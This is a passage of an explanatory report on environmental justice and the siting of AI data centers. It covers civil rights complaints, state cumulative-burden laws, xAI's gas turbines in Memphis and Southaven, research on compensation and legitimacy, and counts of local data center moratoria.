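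The case of the Genesee Power Station, which burns waste wood at the edge of Flint, Michigan, shows how slowly the process could move. A local Catholic center complained in 1992 that the state was about to permit the plant beside a mostly Black neighborhood. EPA reached a decision in January 2017, more than 24 years later, when the plant had been running for about two decades. It found that Michigan had treated Black residents worse than white residents during the permit hearings. The finding did not establish that the plant's pollution was discriminatory, and the plant stayed open.

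In 1998 EPA rejected a complaint from the same center about a proposed steel mill nearby, reasoning that the mill could not have a harmful unequal effect if the air would still meet federal standards. On that reasoning, residents could almost never challenge a plant that qualified for a permit.

Pressure from a complaint sometimes achieved more than a ruling did. In 1996 the chemical company Shintech proposed a $700 million plastics complex in Convent, Louisiana, a mostly Black community on an industrial stretch of the Mississippi River. Law students at Tulane University helped residents file a civil rights complaint and a separate challenge to the air permit. EPA opened a civil rights investigation and objected to the permit on technical grounds. In 1998 the company gave up on Convent and built a smaller plant elsewhere in the state. EPA never ruled on the discrimination claim. Louisiana's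 supreme court then restricted what student law clinics could do, which made it harder for later communities to get the same help.

The clearest court victory came under state law, in a case about gas turbines. Virginia had approved a compressor station in Union Hill, a community founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War. The station would have used turbines to push gas through a pipeline. Virginia law required the state's air board to consider whether a polluting facility suited its location. In *Friends of Buckingham v. State Air Pollution Control Board* (2020), a federal appeals court vacated the permit. A door-to-door survey had found that about 83 percent of nearby residents were people of color, while a federal mapping tool put the share below 40 percent, and the board never decided which figure was right. The board had also assumed that meeting air standards meant nobody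 suffered disproportionate harm. The court wrote that environmental justice "is not merely a box to be checked." The pipeline's owners canceled the project six months later, citing rising costs and legal uncertainty.

The residents of Union Hill only had to show that the board had skipped a question that state law required it to answer. That case is much easier to win than one that requires proof of discriminatory intent, but it depends on having such a law.

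### Federal withdrawal

In 1994, President Clinton issued an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm to minority and low-income communities. Nobody could sue to enforce it, but it gave EPA staff a reason to study the surrounding community before issuing a permit. President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025. In March, EPA announced that it would close its environmental justice offices in Washington and in all ten of its regions. It had already taken down EJScreen, the mapping tool from the Union Hill case, which residents and state officials used to compare neighborhoods. Outside groups put a copy back online.

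An executive order in April 2025 directed every agency to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. That December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rule under Title VI without first asking for public comment. A complaint to EPA that Mississippi's decisions burdened Black neighborhoods would now be very unlikely to succeed, whether or not EPA's own version of the rule remained in effect.

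The federal tool was already failing before 2025. In 2022 the Biden administration's EPA opened a major investigation into how Louisiana regulated pollution in Black communities. The state sued, and EPA dropped the investigation in 2023 without a finding. In 2024 a federal judge barred EPA from enforcing its disparate-impact rules against Louisiana. The system that the Trump administration ended had rarely stopped a plant, but it had sometimes given residents leverage.

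Supporters of the change say that disparate-impact rules treat ordinary statistical differences as wrongdoing and push officials to make decisions based on race. The research on siting does show that an unequal pattern can come from land prices or old zoning. But proof of intent is so rare that requiring it leaves most unequal patterns without a legal remedy, whatever caused them.

### State laws on cumulative burden

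Some states now require regulators to consider the pollution a neighborhood already has before they allow more. New Jersey's law, which Governor Phil Murphy signed in 2020, is the strictest well-established example. It addresses the problem that defeated the Camden residents, because regulators can deny a permit to a plant that meets every air standard.

The law protects "overburdened communities." These are census block groups where at least 35 percent of households have low incomes, at least 40 percent of residents are people of color or members of a state-recognized tribe, or at least 40 percent of households have limited English. It covers eight kinds of facility, including incinerators, large sewage plants and major sources of air pollution. The review has four steps:

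1. The company studies the existing environmental and health burdens in the community and what its facility would add.
2. It holds a public hearing there.
3. The state compares the community's burdens with those of less burdened places in the county or state.
4. If a new facility would add to a burden that is already higher, the state must refuse it, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community.

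Under the state's 2023 rules, a facility qualifies for that exception only if it meets an essential environmental, health or safety need of the residents themselves. Jobs and tax revenue do not count. A power plant for an AI company would have trouble qualifying. For an existing facility, the state can impose conditions on a renewal or expansion but cannot refuse it under this law.

New Jersey's law would apply to many data center power plants because the state treats a source as major at 25 tons of NOx a year. Even the strict permit for Colossus 1 in Memphis allows 87 tons, so the same plant would face review under the law if it were in an overburdened part of New Jersey. Either half of Project Jupiter's original plan in New Mexico would too.

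As of late 2026, New Jersey does not appear to have decided an application under the law for a data center's own power plant. The closest case was a standby gas plant that a sewage agency wanted to build beside the Ironbound, a heavily industrial Newark neighborhood, to keep treating sewage during blackouts. The state approved it in 2024 on the condition that it run mainly in emergencies. Because that plant served an obvious public need, the decision is weak evidence of how the state would treat a gigawatt of turbines for training AI models.

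New York has a similar law, in force since the end of 2024. Regulators there may not approve a new project that would add more than a minimal amount of pollution to a disadvantaged community that bears a disproportionate burden. Massachusetts requires an analysis of cumulative impacts for some air permits but does not require regulators to refuse them.

New York has also come closest to testing such powers on electricity for computing, although it used its climate law. Greenidge Generation runs a gas plant on Seneca Lake that powers bitcoin-mining computers on the same site. In 2022 the state refused to renew the plant's air permit because its emissions conflicted with the state's climate targets. The company appealed and kept the plant running. In 2024 a judge sent the decision back to the state for a fuller explanation, and in 2025 the two sides settled on a new permit with a lower limit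 on greenhouse gases. A state can use a climate law to get emissions cuts from a plant that powers computers, but this plant ran for more than three years between the refusal and the settlement.

Mississippi and Tennessee have no comparable law, and a law like New Jersey's would not have addressed much of the problem at Southaven. New Jersey's review begins when a company applies for a permit, so it would not have covered trailers that Mississippi had declared exempt. It also focuses on the community where a facility stands, but two-thirds of the people in the Southaven hotspot live in another state.

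## What makes a siting decision legitimate to the people who live there

Local legitimacy is the belief among the people affected that the company and officials made a siting decision rightly and that even people who dislike it should accept it. A court can rule on whether a power plant broke the law, but neighbors also judge whether it should be there and who had the right to decide.

A homeowner who gets a job at a data center has an obvious reason to support it. A harder test of the decision's legitimacy is whether her neighbor, who wanted a different outcome and lost, still thinks he got a fair chance. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as a property that leads people to see an authority as appropriate, proper and just. They then defer to it voluntarily, rather than from fear of punishment or expectation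 of reward.

In *Managing Legitimacy*, the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, moral legitimacy on approval of what an organization does, and cognitive legitimacy on people finding something so familiar that they take it for granted. Most people take an electrical substation for granted, but a data center with its own gas plant is too new for that. Its developer has to win people over with benefits, which work only while the money lasts, or persuade them that the project is right.

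### How legitimacy differs from legality, majorities and quiet

A plant can have every permit it needs while its neighbors still feel that a company forced it on them. Most residents of a city can also approve of a plant that the people living beside it resent, because most of them don't breathe its exhaust.

Silence from residents is even weaker evidence of consent. The first trailers arrived at the Southaven plant on August 1. The Rev. Robert Tipton Jr., who leads the NAACP branch in DeSoto County, Mississippi, learned that the plant was polluting the area in the fall of 2025, according to Earthjustice, so his silence that August could not reasonably be read as consent.

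Companies often speak of a "social license," a phrase from the mining industry for the informal acceptance that lets a project go ahead without disruption. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned in July 2026 that the social license for future data centers was at risk unless officials and developers dealt openly with residents' concerns. The idea is useful to developers because it describes a business risk, but a project with a social license isn't necessarily legitimate. It may avoid disruption only because its opponents have no lawyers.

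People can also be wrong about whether a decision deserves their acceptance. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) distinguishes being seen to meet people's expectations from actually meeting them. In June 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's main business group, mailed residents near Colossus 1 a card with the logos of nine agencies that it said had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the site. Two of the nine told ProPublica and its reporting partner that they had no such authority, and only two clearly oversaw the site's effects on air and health. The chamber official who wrote the text said he had used the word "regulatory" loosely. Residents who believed the card would have seen the project as more legitimate because they thought it had more oversight than it did.

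### Fair procedures and fair shares

People who lose a case often accept the result if they think the procedure was fair. According to Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, they judge a procedure partly by how officials make the decision, including whether people get a voice and whether the decision-maker is neutral. They also judge it by how officials treat them, where respect and trust matter.

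Most of the evidence that fair procedures make decisions more legitimate comes from settings such as courts, policing and workplaces. *Governing amid Diversity*, an article on whether this also holds for national government, notes that earlier studies almost all covered local authorities whom people had dealt with in person. A county health hearing fits that description better than a state board in Mississippi whose decisions affect the air in Memphis. The stakes also differ, since a driver pays a speeding ticket once but a neighbor may breathe exhaust for years. Officials could also misuse the research by running a courteous hearing to make people accept a bad result.

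A fair procedure is therefore not enough. The political theorist David Schlosberg (2004), in *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, argues that environmental movements ask for three things:

- **Distribution:** a fair share of environmental risks and benefits.
- **Participation:** a real part in making the decisions.
- **Recognition:** respect for the community as people whose history, knowledge and way of life count.

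Many philosophers, following John Rawls, treat justice mainly as a question of distribution. Schlosberg draws on Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser, who asked why some groups keep getting the worse share. They answered, in part, that society holds those groups in low regard. People whom officials do not take seriously stop taking part in public decisions, and the decisions then go against them.

The philosopher David Miller objects that recognition is not a separate part of justice, because nobody can run a fair procedure or distribution without respecting the people involved. Schlosberg replies that theorists who assume this respect leave out the difficult part of the problem, since a fair distribution will never come about without it. He also denies that the state can distribute recognition as it does housing aid, because recognition is a relationship among people that also exists outside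 government.

This dispute is partly about how to sort ideas, but recognition identifies a failure that procedural and distributive justice can miss. Residents will notice if officials let them speak and pay them compensation but dismiss what they say about their own illnesses.

### A plant that neighbors hear about too late

Most officials representing Colossus 1's neighbors learned of the project at about the same time as the public. The chamber announced it on June 5, 2024. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the city council member for the district, heard about it on the evening news, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). Other council members found out that day or the night before.

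Memphis Mayor Paul Young, the chamber of commerce and officials at the local and state utilities knew about xAI's computer before it was announced. Officials at Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city utility, had signed nondisclosure agreements. Young later wrote in a City of Memphis bulletin that nobody had asked him to sign one. At the announcement, the chamber's president, Ted Townsend, declined to say where the computer would be, citing "global security concerns." Gas turbines began to appear at the site that month, and xAI was running the computer by early September.

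Very little of this required a public decision. The old Electrolux factory already had industrial zoning. xAI also turned down tax incentives, which would have required a review by government bodies, according to ProPublica. Supporters cite that choice as proof of the company's good faith, and it does mean more tax money for the city. It also removed a chance for local officials to ask questions in public, though no evidence has emerged that xAI turned down the incentives for that reason.

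TVA's board approved xAI's request for more grid power in a public vote in Murray, Kentucky, in November 2024, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). By then xAI's computer had been running for two months. One board member, Beth Geer, urged TVA to help reduce the pollution burden on people in Memphis. Environmental groups also complained that the local utility's deal with xAI had bypassed the utility's own board and the city council, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Say xAI Deal Sidestepped MLGW Board, Memphis City Council*.

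Some secrecy can be reasonable before a company has secured its building. Naming a preferred site too early may raise land prices and reveal the company's plans to rivals, and a city that insists on openness may lose the project to one that doesn't. These reasons no longer apply once the company has its building, so they do not explain why residents could not learn, in the following weeks, how many turbines xAI would bring and what those turbines would emit.

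If the turbines had been fully legal and nearly harmless, the neighbors would have had much less to complain about, but no way of knowing it. Early notice lets residents and their experts check a company's figures while changes are still easy to make. In Memphis, the utility issued fact sheets and joined a community forum only after an outcry. When NPR reporters requested its contracts with xAI, it refused because they weren't citizens of Tennessee.

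### Hearings held after the turbines started

Residents of Memphis had one chance to hear from xAI in person, at a county hearing in April 2025 on its application for 15 permanent turbines. The company was already running turbines at the site, as Blackmore reported in *Black Folks To Elon Musk*. xAI executive Brent Mayo read a statement about meeting the highest emission standards and left before public comments began. The county approved the permit in July without publicly explaining why.

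Residents spoke at the hearing, but without the county's reasons they could not judge whether it was neutral. The executive showed them a small but clear sign of disrespect by leaving early. The year before, KeShaun Pearson, who runs the nonprofit Memphis Community Against Pollution, had said that xAI found residents "not even valuable enough to have a conversation with."

Other meetings were private, including at least 12 that the chamber held by invitation only. Young wrote that in February 2025 he brought together xAI, environmental advocates and a leading critic. By his account, the meeting ended in "handshakes, hugs" and a plan to meet monthly, but the critic never came back. Private talks can settle details that a crowded hearing can't, but people who weren't there have no way to know what anyone conceded on their behalf.

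According to the NAACP, hundreds of people attended a state hearing in Southaven in early 2026 on the 41 permanent turbines. At least 27 trailer-mounted turbines, which never had their own hearing, were running by then. In both cities, officials invited comments on a planned plant while a dirtier one ran next to the site.

Both hearings came too late to settle whether there should be a power plant there at all, because the data center already depended on one. They were technically on time, since the company had not yet built the plant that was up for approval, but residents were in effect commenting on how clean that plant should be. That question deserves a hearing, though a hearing held before any turbine arrived could also have considered other sites, a smaller plant or a later opening.

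### When the city gains and the nearest neighborhood objects

Supporters of xAI's data center in Memphis have a serious case. In the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024), Doug McGowen, who heads the city utility, MLGW, said that reusing a former factory and its utility lines was just what the city had been looking for. MLGW forecast more than 300 well-paid jobs and a recycled-water plant that would reduce withdrawals from the aquifer, the city's source of drinking water, by up to 10 million gallons a day. Mark White, a Republican state representative, told WREG that xAI was a "golden opportunity" for surrounding communities.

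Young made the argument most fully, writing that neighborhoods which had "endured decades of disinvestment" could now get repairs to roads and homes. "I'm choosing Memphis," he wrote. "I'm choosing investment." One person quoted in The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* asked whether the community was better off without the project or "with an additional $32 million to invest" in its schools, roads and housing.

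xAI generates tax revenue, though less than some supporters suggested. The chamber expected city and county taxes to reach as much as $100 million in 2026. In March 2026, the county projected that its share could reach almost $28 million, up from $12.5 million, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*. If the city again collects about as much as the county, as it did in the first year, the combined figure would be closer to $56 million.

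Evidence for the jobs is thinner. In September 2024 xAI listed 37 openings, and most were in California.

Marilyn Gooch, whose family has lived in Boxtown for seven generations, told reporters that "not all money is good money." She had gone to a chamber presentation on the project at a church, planning to ask questions, but gave up after the speaker focused on finances.

Boxtown's history helps explain her answer. Formerly enslaved people founded the neighborhood after the Civil War and built homes from scrap boxcars. Some homes there still had no running water or electricity in the 1970s, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Under pressure, company cancels Tennessee pipeline*. Residents who waited a century for basic services have reason to doubt that the city will look after them once it has a stake in a polluter's success. Schlosberg's idea of recognition applies because the offer of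 money did not address that doubt.

Boxtown had also recently won a fight against a crude oil pipeline. Plains All American and Valero planned to run the 49-mile Byhalia Connection through Black neighborhoods in southwest Memphis. At a community meeting, a land agent for the project said the developers had taken "a point of least resistance." The company denied that race or class had influenced the route. Residents formed Memphis Community Against the Pipeline and worked with Protect Our Aquifer, a local group, and the Southern Environmental Law Center. The companies canceled the project in July 2021.

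The Byhalia pipeline's developers blamed the pandemic for its cancellation, according to e-mc2.gr's *'Sometimes the Good Guys Win'* (2021), so the protests may not have been the only cause. But the campaign left behind an organization that became Memphis Community Against Pollution. One of its founders, Justin J. Pearson, now represents Boxtown in the state legislature, and he and his brother KeShaun led much of the opposition to xAI.

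The same neighborhood was better organized than before but had much less success against xAI. The pipeline's developers needed land from owners who did not want to sell, and had to go to court to try to take it. xAI needed only a lease on an empty factory from a willing landlord. Organizing works much better when residents have something the company needs, and in 2024 they had nothing xAI needed.

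It isn't clear that most Memphis residents wanted the project, because neither they nor the city council voted on whether to host it. The council's 11–0 vote in August 2025 decided how to spend the tax revenue, as Dries (2025) reported in *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue, MATA money, Oak Court OK*.

Even a clear majority in favor would not make the decision legitimate in Boxtown. The city expected about $13 million from Colossus 1 in the first year, or about $21 for each of its roughly 610,000 residents. Majority rule works well for decisions whose burdens fall on everybody, such as a sales tax. Claro's *Exchange Relationships and the Environment* describes waste sites as the opposite case, where a large population benefits and the risks are concentrated on the host community. A neighborhood could accept losing such a vote once if other neighborhoods took their turn hosting, but Boxtown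 already had more than its share of industry.

### Whether payment buys acceptance

Wolsink and Devilee, who study siting conflicts, explain that paying residents to accept a facility is based on the assumption that they oppose it because they bear the burdens while the benefits are spread more widely. On this view, a large enough payment should make up the difference.

The best-known evidence that paying residents can reduce their support for a site comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents around Wolfenschiessen, a possible site for storing low- and medium-level radioactive waste. They found that 50.8 percent would accept the site. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament paid every resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, and support fell to 24.6 percent. The size of the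 payment made no significant difference, and only one person who refused the first offer accepted a higher one.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that money had crowded out civic duty. Many residents had been willing to take the waste because it had to go somewhere, but that reason lost its force once they were offered money.

The survey offered only hypothetical payments, and asking the same people twice in a row may have prompted some to show that money would not sway them. Later events also complicate its lesson. In 1994 the town negotiated annual payments with the developer, and its residents voted for the site. Voters in the surrounding canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state, rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002.

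Later studies, mostly about wind farms and power lines, found less dramatic effects. Simora's *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, a randomized experiment in Germany with about 10,000 observations, found that payments to the community had no effect on acceptance of a new power line and that payments to households lowered it. But *Can't buy me acceptance?*, a study of 811 Germans, found that cheaper electricity and payments to the municipality made people more willing to accept a wind farm near their homes. Willingness rose among supporters and people without strong views, but not among the small group of firm opponents.

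Lindvall, Elwing and colleagues (2025), in *Wind energy acceptability across five major economies*, surveyed people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Compensation modestly raised support among people who initially opposed wind power and made some supporters more skeptical. Part of this would happen anyway, since people at one end of a scale can only move toward the other. Right-leaning respondents reacted more favorably to payment in the United States and less favorably in India and South Africa.

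Timing and procedure seem to matter at least as much as the amount of compensation. *Public Responses to Community Compensation* (Terwel, Koudenburg and Mors, 2014) found that people's reactions to an offer depended on whether the company had consulted residents first. Co-author Emma ter Mors warns on a Leiden University page that a badly handled offer can rule out acceptance altogether, especially if it comes late and as a way to win people over. That would fit the Swiss case, where residents rejected a payment offered without warning in a survey but accepted one their town had negotiated.

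Crowding out is probably a smaller risk for AI data centers than for nuclear waste. Few people feel a civic duty to host one, so a payment has less duty to displace. The more likely problem is that residents will see the payment as a bribe. Breakey, Bossi and colleagues (2025) accept that community benefit schemes can be justified as compensation or on grounds of fairness, but critics have compared such schemes to bribery almost from the start. The difference depends on what the payer gets in return. Paying to repair a harm is ordinary compensation, but it comes much closer to bribery if residents are expected to stop asking about the harm in exchange.

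Direct evidence on data centers is limited. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people who opposed a local data center, or had no opinion, how much money would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everyone in the Southaven hotspot would cost about $1.2 billion, which a developer could plausibly afford. But answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to real bargaining, and the survey did not ask about a gas plant. Even if the answers held, a $10,000 payment would fail to win over half of those who opposed the data center or had no opinion.

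### Benefit agreements and Memphis's tax sharing

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local groups specific benefits, such as jobs, parks or pollution controls, and the groups usually agree to support the project or at least not to fight it. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recommends such agreements, along with audits and reporting requirements, to make data centers more transparent. The main advantage of these agreements is that residents can bargain over the pollution itself and sue if the developer breaks its promise. Their main weakness is that someone must decide which groups represent the neighborhood.

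Memphis calls its own measure a Community Benefit Ordinance, but it is a way of sharing tax revenue and involves no contract with residents. Under the City of Memphis' *Ordinance No. 5953*, the city sets aside an amount equal to 25 percent of its property taxes on AI facilities for public projects within five miles of them. Several conditions weaken that promise:

- The council must approve the money each year and can choose not to.
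- The amount shrinks if other public bodies spend money specifically on the same areas.
- Once total spending from all public sources reaches $100 million, the council must review whether to continue.
- The money can go only to land inside Memphis, so residents of Southaven receive none of it even though the turbines stand in their city.

The first year's share came to $3.28 million. About 11,000 homes are in the zone around Colossus 1, so this is roughly $300 a home. In July 2026 Young proposed how to spend it, according to the Tri-State Defender. The main items were:

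| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Home repair loans | $1,400,000 |
| Community cleanup | $500,000 |
| Grants for crime prevention and social programs | $400,000 |
| Cleanup of illegal dumping | $334,000 |
| Boarding up or demolishing vacant buildings | $330,000 |
| Environmental education | $100,000 |
| Environmental testing and reporting | $100,000 |

The repair loans go up to $30,000, and the city forgives them after five years if the owner stays. If every borrower took the maximum, the money would cover about 47 homes.

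The city's plan for spending xAI's tax payments reflects what residents asked for. The city surveyed about 250 people, three-quarters of them from the affected communities, and home repairs ranked first. But MLK50's *38109 residents asked how to spend money from xAI tax payments* (2025) shows the limits of the survey. Residents ranked possible uses of the money, such as road repairs and public safety, a year after the data center opened, and nobody had asked them beforehand what would make it acceptable.

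The ordinance does avoid the worst feature of a bribe, because residents can benefit without giving up the right to object or sue. The money comes from taxes that xAI owes anyway, so it does not depend on the company's goodwill, but it also costs xAI nothing extra and gives the company no reason to pollute less. Only about 3 percent of the first year's money would go toward testing the air.

The Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* reported that the company's total bill was just over $30 million, far less than its claimed $12 billion investment implied. The bill is about 0.25 percent of that investment. A higher assessment would have increased the neighborhoods' share as well as the city's.

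### The "not in my back yard" charge

Developers and officials often accuse opponents of being NIMBYs, people who want the benefits of a facility as long as somebody else lives next to it. The charge has some support. Lindvall and colleagues cite several studies in which people exposed to wind turbines accepted them less than people who were not.

Living near a facility does not show that a person's objection to it is selfish. A true NIMBY would support the same plant in somebody else's neighborhood. The research that Lindvall and colleagues review links opposition to distrust of developers, attachment to a place and the sense that officials shut people out. Someone who objects for these reasons could object just as strongly to a similar plant in another town. Nationally, only 8 percent of people who oppose data centers know of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become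 the face of AI backlash* (2026).

The NIMBY label fits Boxtown especially badly. KeShaun Pearson objects to running "the future of technology" on fossil fuels, an objection that would apply to gas plants anywhere. LaTricea Adams, who founded the environmental justice group Young, Gifted & Green, told NPR that "there's a way to do this right" and asked for more openness and mutual benefit. Boxtown also already hosts heavy industry for the whole region, so it can hardly be accused of refusing its share.

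A neighbor's objection can be correct even if she only wants to protect the value of her house, because the turbines emit the same amount of NOx whatever her motive.

### Does local consent give a few people a veto?

If every neighborhood could refuse a project, a few hundred people could block something that benefits millions. Cities need sewage plants and power lines, and each burdens somebody. Residents with a veto could also hold out for huge payments. Companies would then build wherever people could not refuse, and the siting research suggests which neighborhoods those would be. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, made a milder version of this argument when he told S&P Global that moratoriums push investment toward places with more predictable rules.

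This is a strong argument against requiring everyone's consent, but a weaker one against legitimacy, which requires only that people who lose can see that the decision was fair. Many would accept a sewage plant they had voted against if officials had compared several sites openly, explained the choice and limited the smell.

The people who block a project don't always live near it. In Switzerland, the host town approved a project that the canton rejected. Brookings reported that Maine's legislature voted in 2026 to pause data center permits statewide, and that the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project with strong local support. Giving every level of government a veto would stop projects that the people living nearest to them want.

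The objection also depends on what the neighbors are asking for. Radioactive waste has to go somewhere and few places are suitable, but a data center can go in many places. Most of the demands in Memphis and Southaven were for permits before operation, better pollution controls and honest information. Meeting them would have cost xAI money and delayed it by some months, but Colossus 2 could still have been built. The veto argument is strongest against people who would reject any plant on any terms.

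Some procedures give residents real influence without a veto. A state could identify suitable industrial sites in advance, set pollution limits that no majority can waive, and let communities bid for projects or refuse them while other sites remain. If no community volunteers, the state could hold a lottery among the suitable sites. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) found that people accept lotteries only when every site in the draw is an efficient choice. Private developers choose their own sites, so a state would need new powers to run such a system for data centers.

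All of these procedures rely on a government that answers to everyone affected. No government below the federal level answered to everyone affected by Southaven's turbines. Most of the people in the hotspot live in Tennessee and cannot vote for the Mississippi officials whose agencies let the plant run.

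## Why communities oppose data centers, and the bans and rules that followed

Residents cannot vote out officials in another state, but they can press their own town or county to refuse data centers, and in 2026 hundreds of communities did. Most of these fights were about water, electricity bills and secrecy. Fewer were about exhaust, because most data centers get their power from the grid. This matters because a rule that protects household bills can leave air pollution unchanged or make it worse.

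### What opponents say they object to

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who opposed it strongly. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. In April, Gallup asked members of its panel to give their reasons in their own words.

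| Reason | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Uses too many resources | 50% |
| – water, specifically | 18% |
| – energy, specifically | 18% |
| Harms local quality of life (traffic, crowding, loss of land for other uses) | about 20% |
| Costs residents money (utility bills, cost of living, public funds) | about 20% |
| Pollutes the air or water, or makes noise | 16% |

Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself. The last row also includes noise and water pollution, so fewer than one in six opponents named air pollution.

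Pollution ranks higher when the survey question is broader. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, found that 59 percent would think of higher energy or water prices, 50 percent would think of environmental harm such as pollution, and about 27 percent would think of jobs. In local campaigns, water comes first. It was an issue in more than 40 percent of the data center fights that Heatmap Pro, a service that tracks disputes over energy projects, reviewed for 2025, ahead of energy use and electricity prices, Gizmodo reported.

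Pollsters seldom list secrecy among the complaints about data centers. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the consultancy Carbon Direct, covers 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled since January 2024. In all seven projects that it examines closely, opponents complained about a lack of transparency. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google hid behind a shell company for nearly six months, until a resident's records request helped a reporter expose it. Google withdrew minutes before the deciding council vote.

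Tax breaks and farmland are also concerns, mostly in particular places. Virginia gives up about $1.6 billion a year through its data center tax exemption, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* Generous offers from developers don't always win approval. DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion project even though its developer had offered more wide-ranging investments and protections than any other, according to Kertscher (2026), in *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*.

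Researchers disagree about how much of the opposition comes from dislike of AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a randomized experiment that compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but they judged data centers by their views of the AI industry.

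Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, while people's expectations of AI did not change. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, yet 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. Dislike of AI may explain how much opposition there is, but it does not explain the rise. Opinions of the companies could also have worsened while expectations of the technology stayed the same.

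Annenberg's 49 percent and Gallup's 71 percent come from about the same weeks. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and in the summer a quarter did. Gallup's question offered only support or opposition. The trend within the same survey is therefore more reliable than the level in any single survey.

### Where air pollution comes first

Public health tends to be the main complaint where a developer wants to burn gas beside the data center. Among Gutierrez's seven case studies, it was the main complaint only in the one that included a gas plant.

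The developer Balico wanted to build a data center campus with a 3,500 MW gas plant in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a rural area with low incomes. Local groups worked with the county's NAACP branch and the Southern Environmental Law Center to oppose the project. Three days before the county supervisors voted in April 2025, the law center released a Harvard estimate that the plant would cause $625 million in health costs. Residents repeated the figure at the hearing, and the supervisors rejected the rezoning 6–1. The supervisors also heard many objections about rural character and closed-door talks, so the health study may not have decided the vote.

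Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces the national movement against data centers to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought xAI's turbines. The complaint changed as the movement spread. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people on their doorsteps bring up utility bills and data centers almost every time.

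Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) suggests that voters are more receptive to data centers that run on clean energy. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned the poll and has an interest in that result. Still, if developers build even part of the gas capacity they have proposed, air pollution will probably become a leading complaint in many more places.

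### Who opposes, and who wins

Gallup found majorities against local data centers in every party. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that data centers "don't have a partisan friend." In Gallup's poll, 56 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans were strongly opposed. Total opposition did not differ meaningfully by race, income or education, or between cities and the countryside. It was highest in the Midwest (76 percent) and South (75 percent) and lowest in the West (63 percent).

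Democrats and Republicans differ more over data centers' effect on the environment than over their effect on home energy costs. In Pew Research Center's January 2026 survey, half of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans considered data centers mostly bad for the environment, while 44 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans considered them mostly bad for home energy costs. A campaign about electricity bills can therefore recruit from both parties more easily than one about emissions.

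Opposition is about as common among poor and minority Americans as among others, but successful opposition is less common among them. Gutierrez compared the neighborhoods within three miles of the 46 stopped or stalled projects with the rest of the country. Only four projects had neighborhoods in the top fifth nationally for their share of people of color, and only two for their share of low-income residents. If the projects had been scattered at random, one might expect about nine on each measure.

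That gap is suggestive, but the comparison is rough. Gutierrez did not examine projects that went ahead, and developers may have proposed few sites in such neighborhoods. Hernandez-Cortes and her colleagues found that planned data centers are in tracts with less poverty than average. To show that poorer communities lose more often, researchers would need to compare the communities that won with those that lost, across all proposals.

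Access to news may be part of the reason. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) found that in 60 percent of counties with at least three news outlets, local or regional journalists had covered a project by the month it first appeared in public records, compared with 40 percent of counties with fewer outlets. Yet counties with and without this early coverage later adopted restrictions at similar rates.

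### How many places have acted

Published counts of local bans in 2026 range from 76 to more than 600, mainly because they cover different things. The National League of Cities listed local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The list is not exhaustive. A Georgia Tech tracker found almost 40 local moratoriums in Georgia alone, more than half the League's national total.

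Two later counts are several times larger. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) counted restrictions as well as bans, while ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted places that had passed a moratorium or ban. NationofChange's broader definition probably explains why its August figure is higher than ABC 10's October figure.

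| Source | What was counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Route Fifty | Local governments that tried to pass a moratorium or ban | 76 |
| Brookings, July | Localities that had approved a moratorium | at least 100 |
| NationofChange, August | Counties and towns with restrictions or bans | more than 530 |
| ABC 10 News San Diego, October | Towns, cities and counties that had passed a moratorium or ban | nearly 500 |
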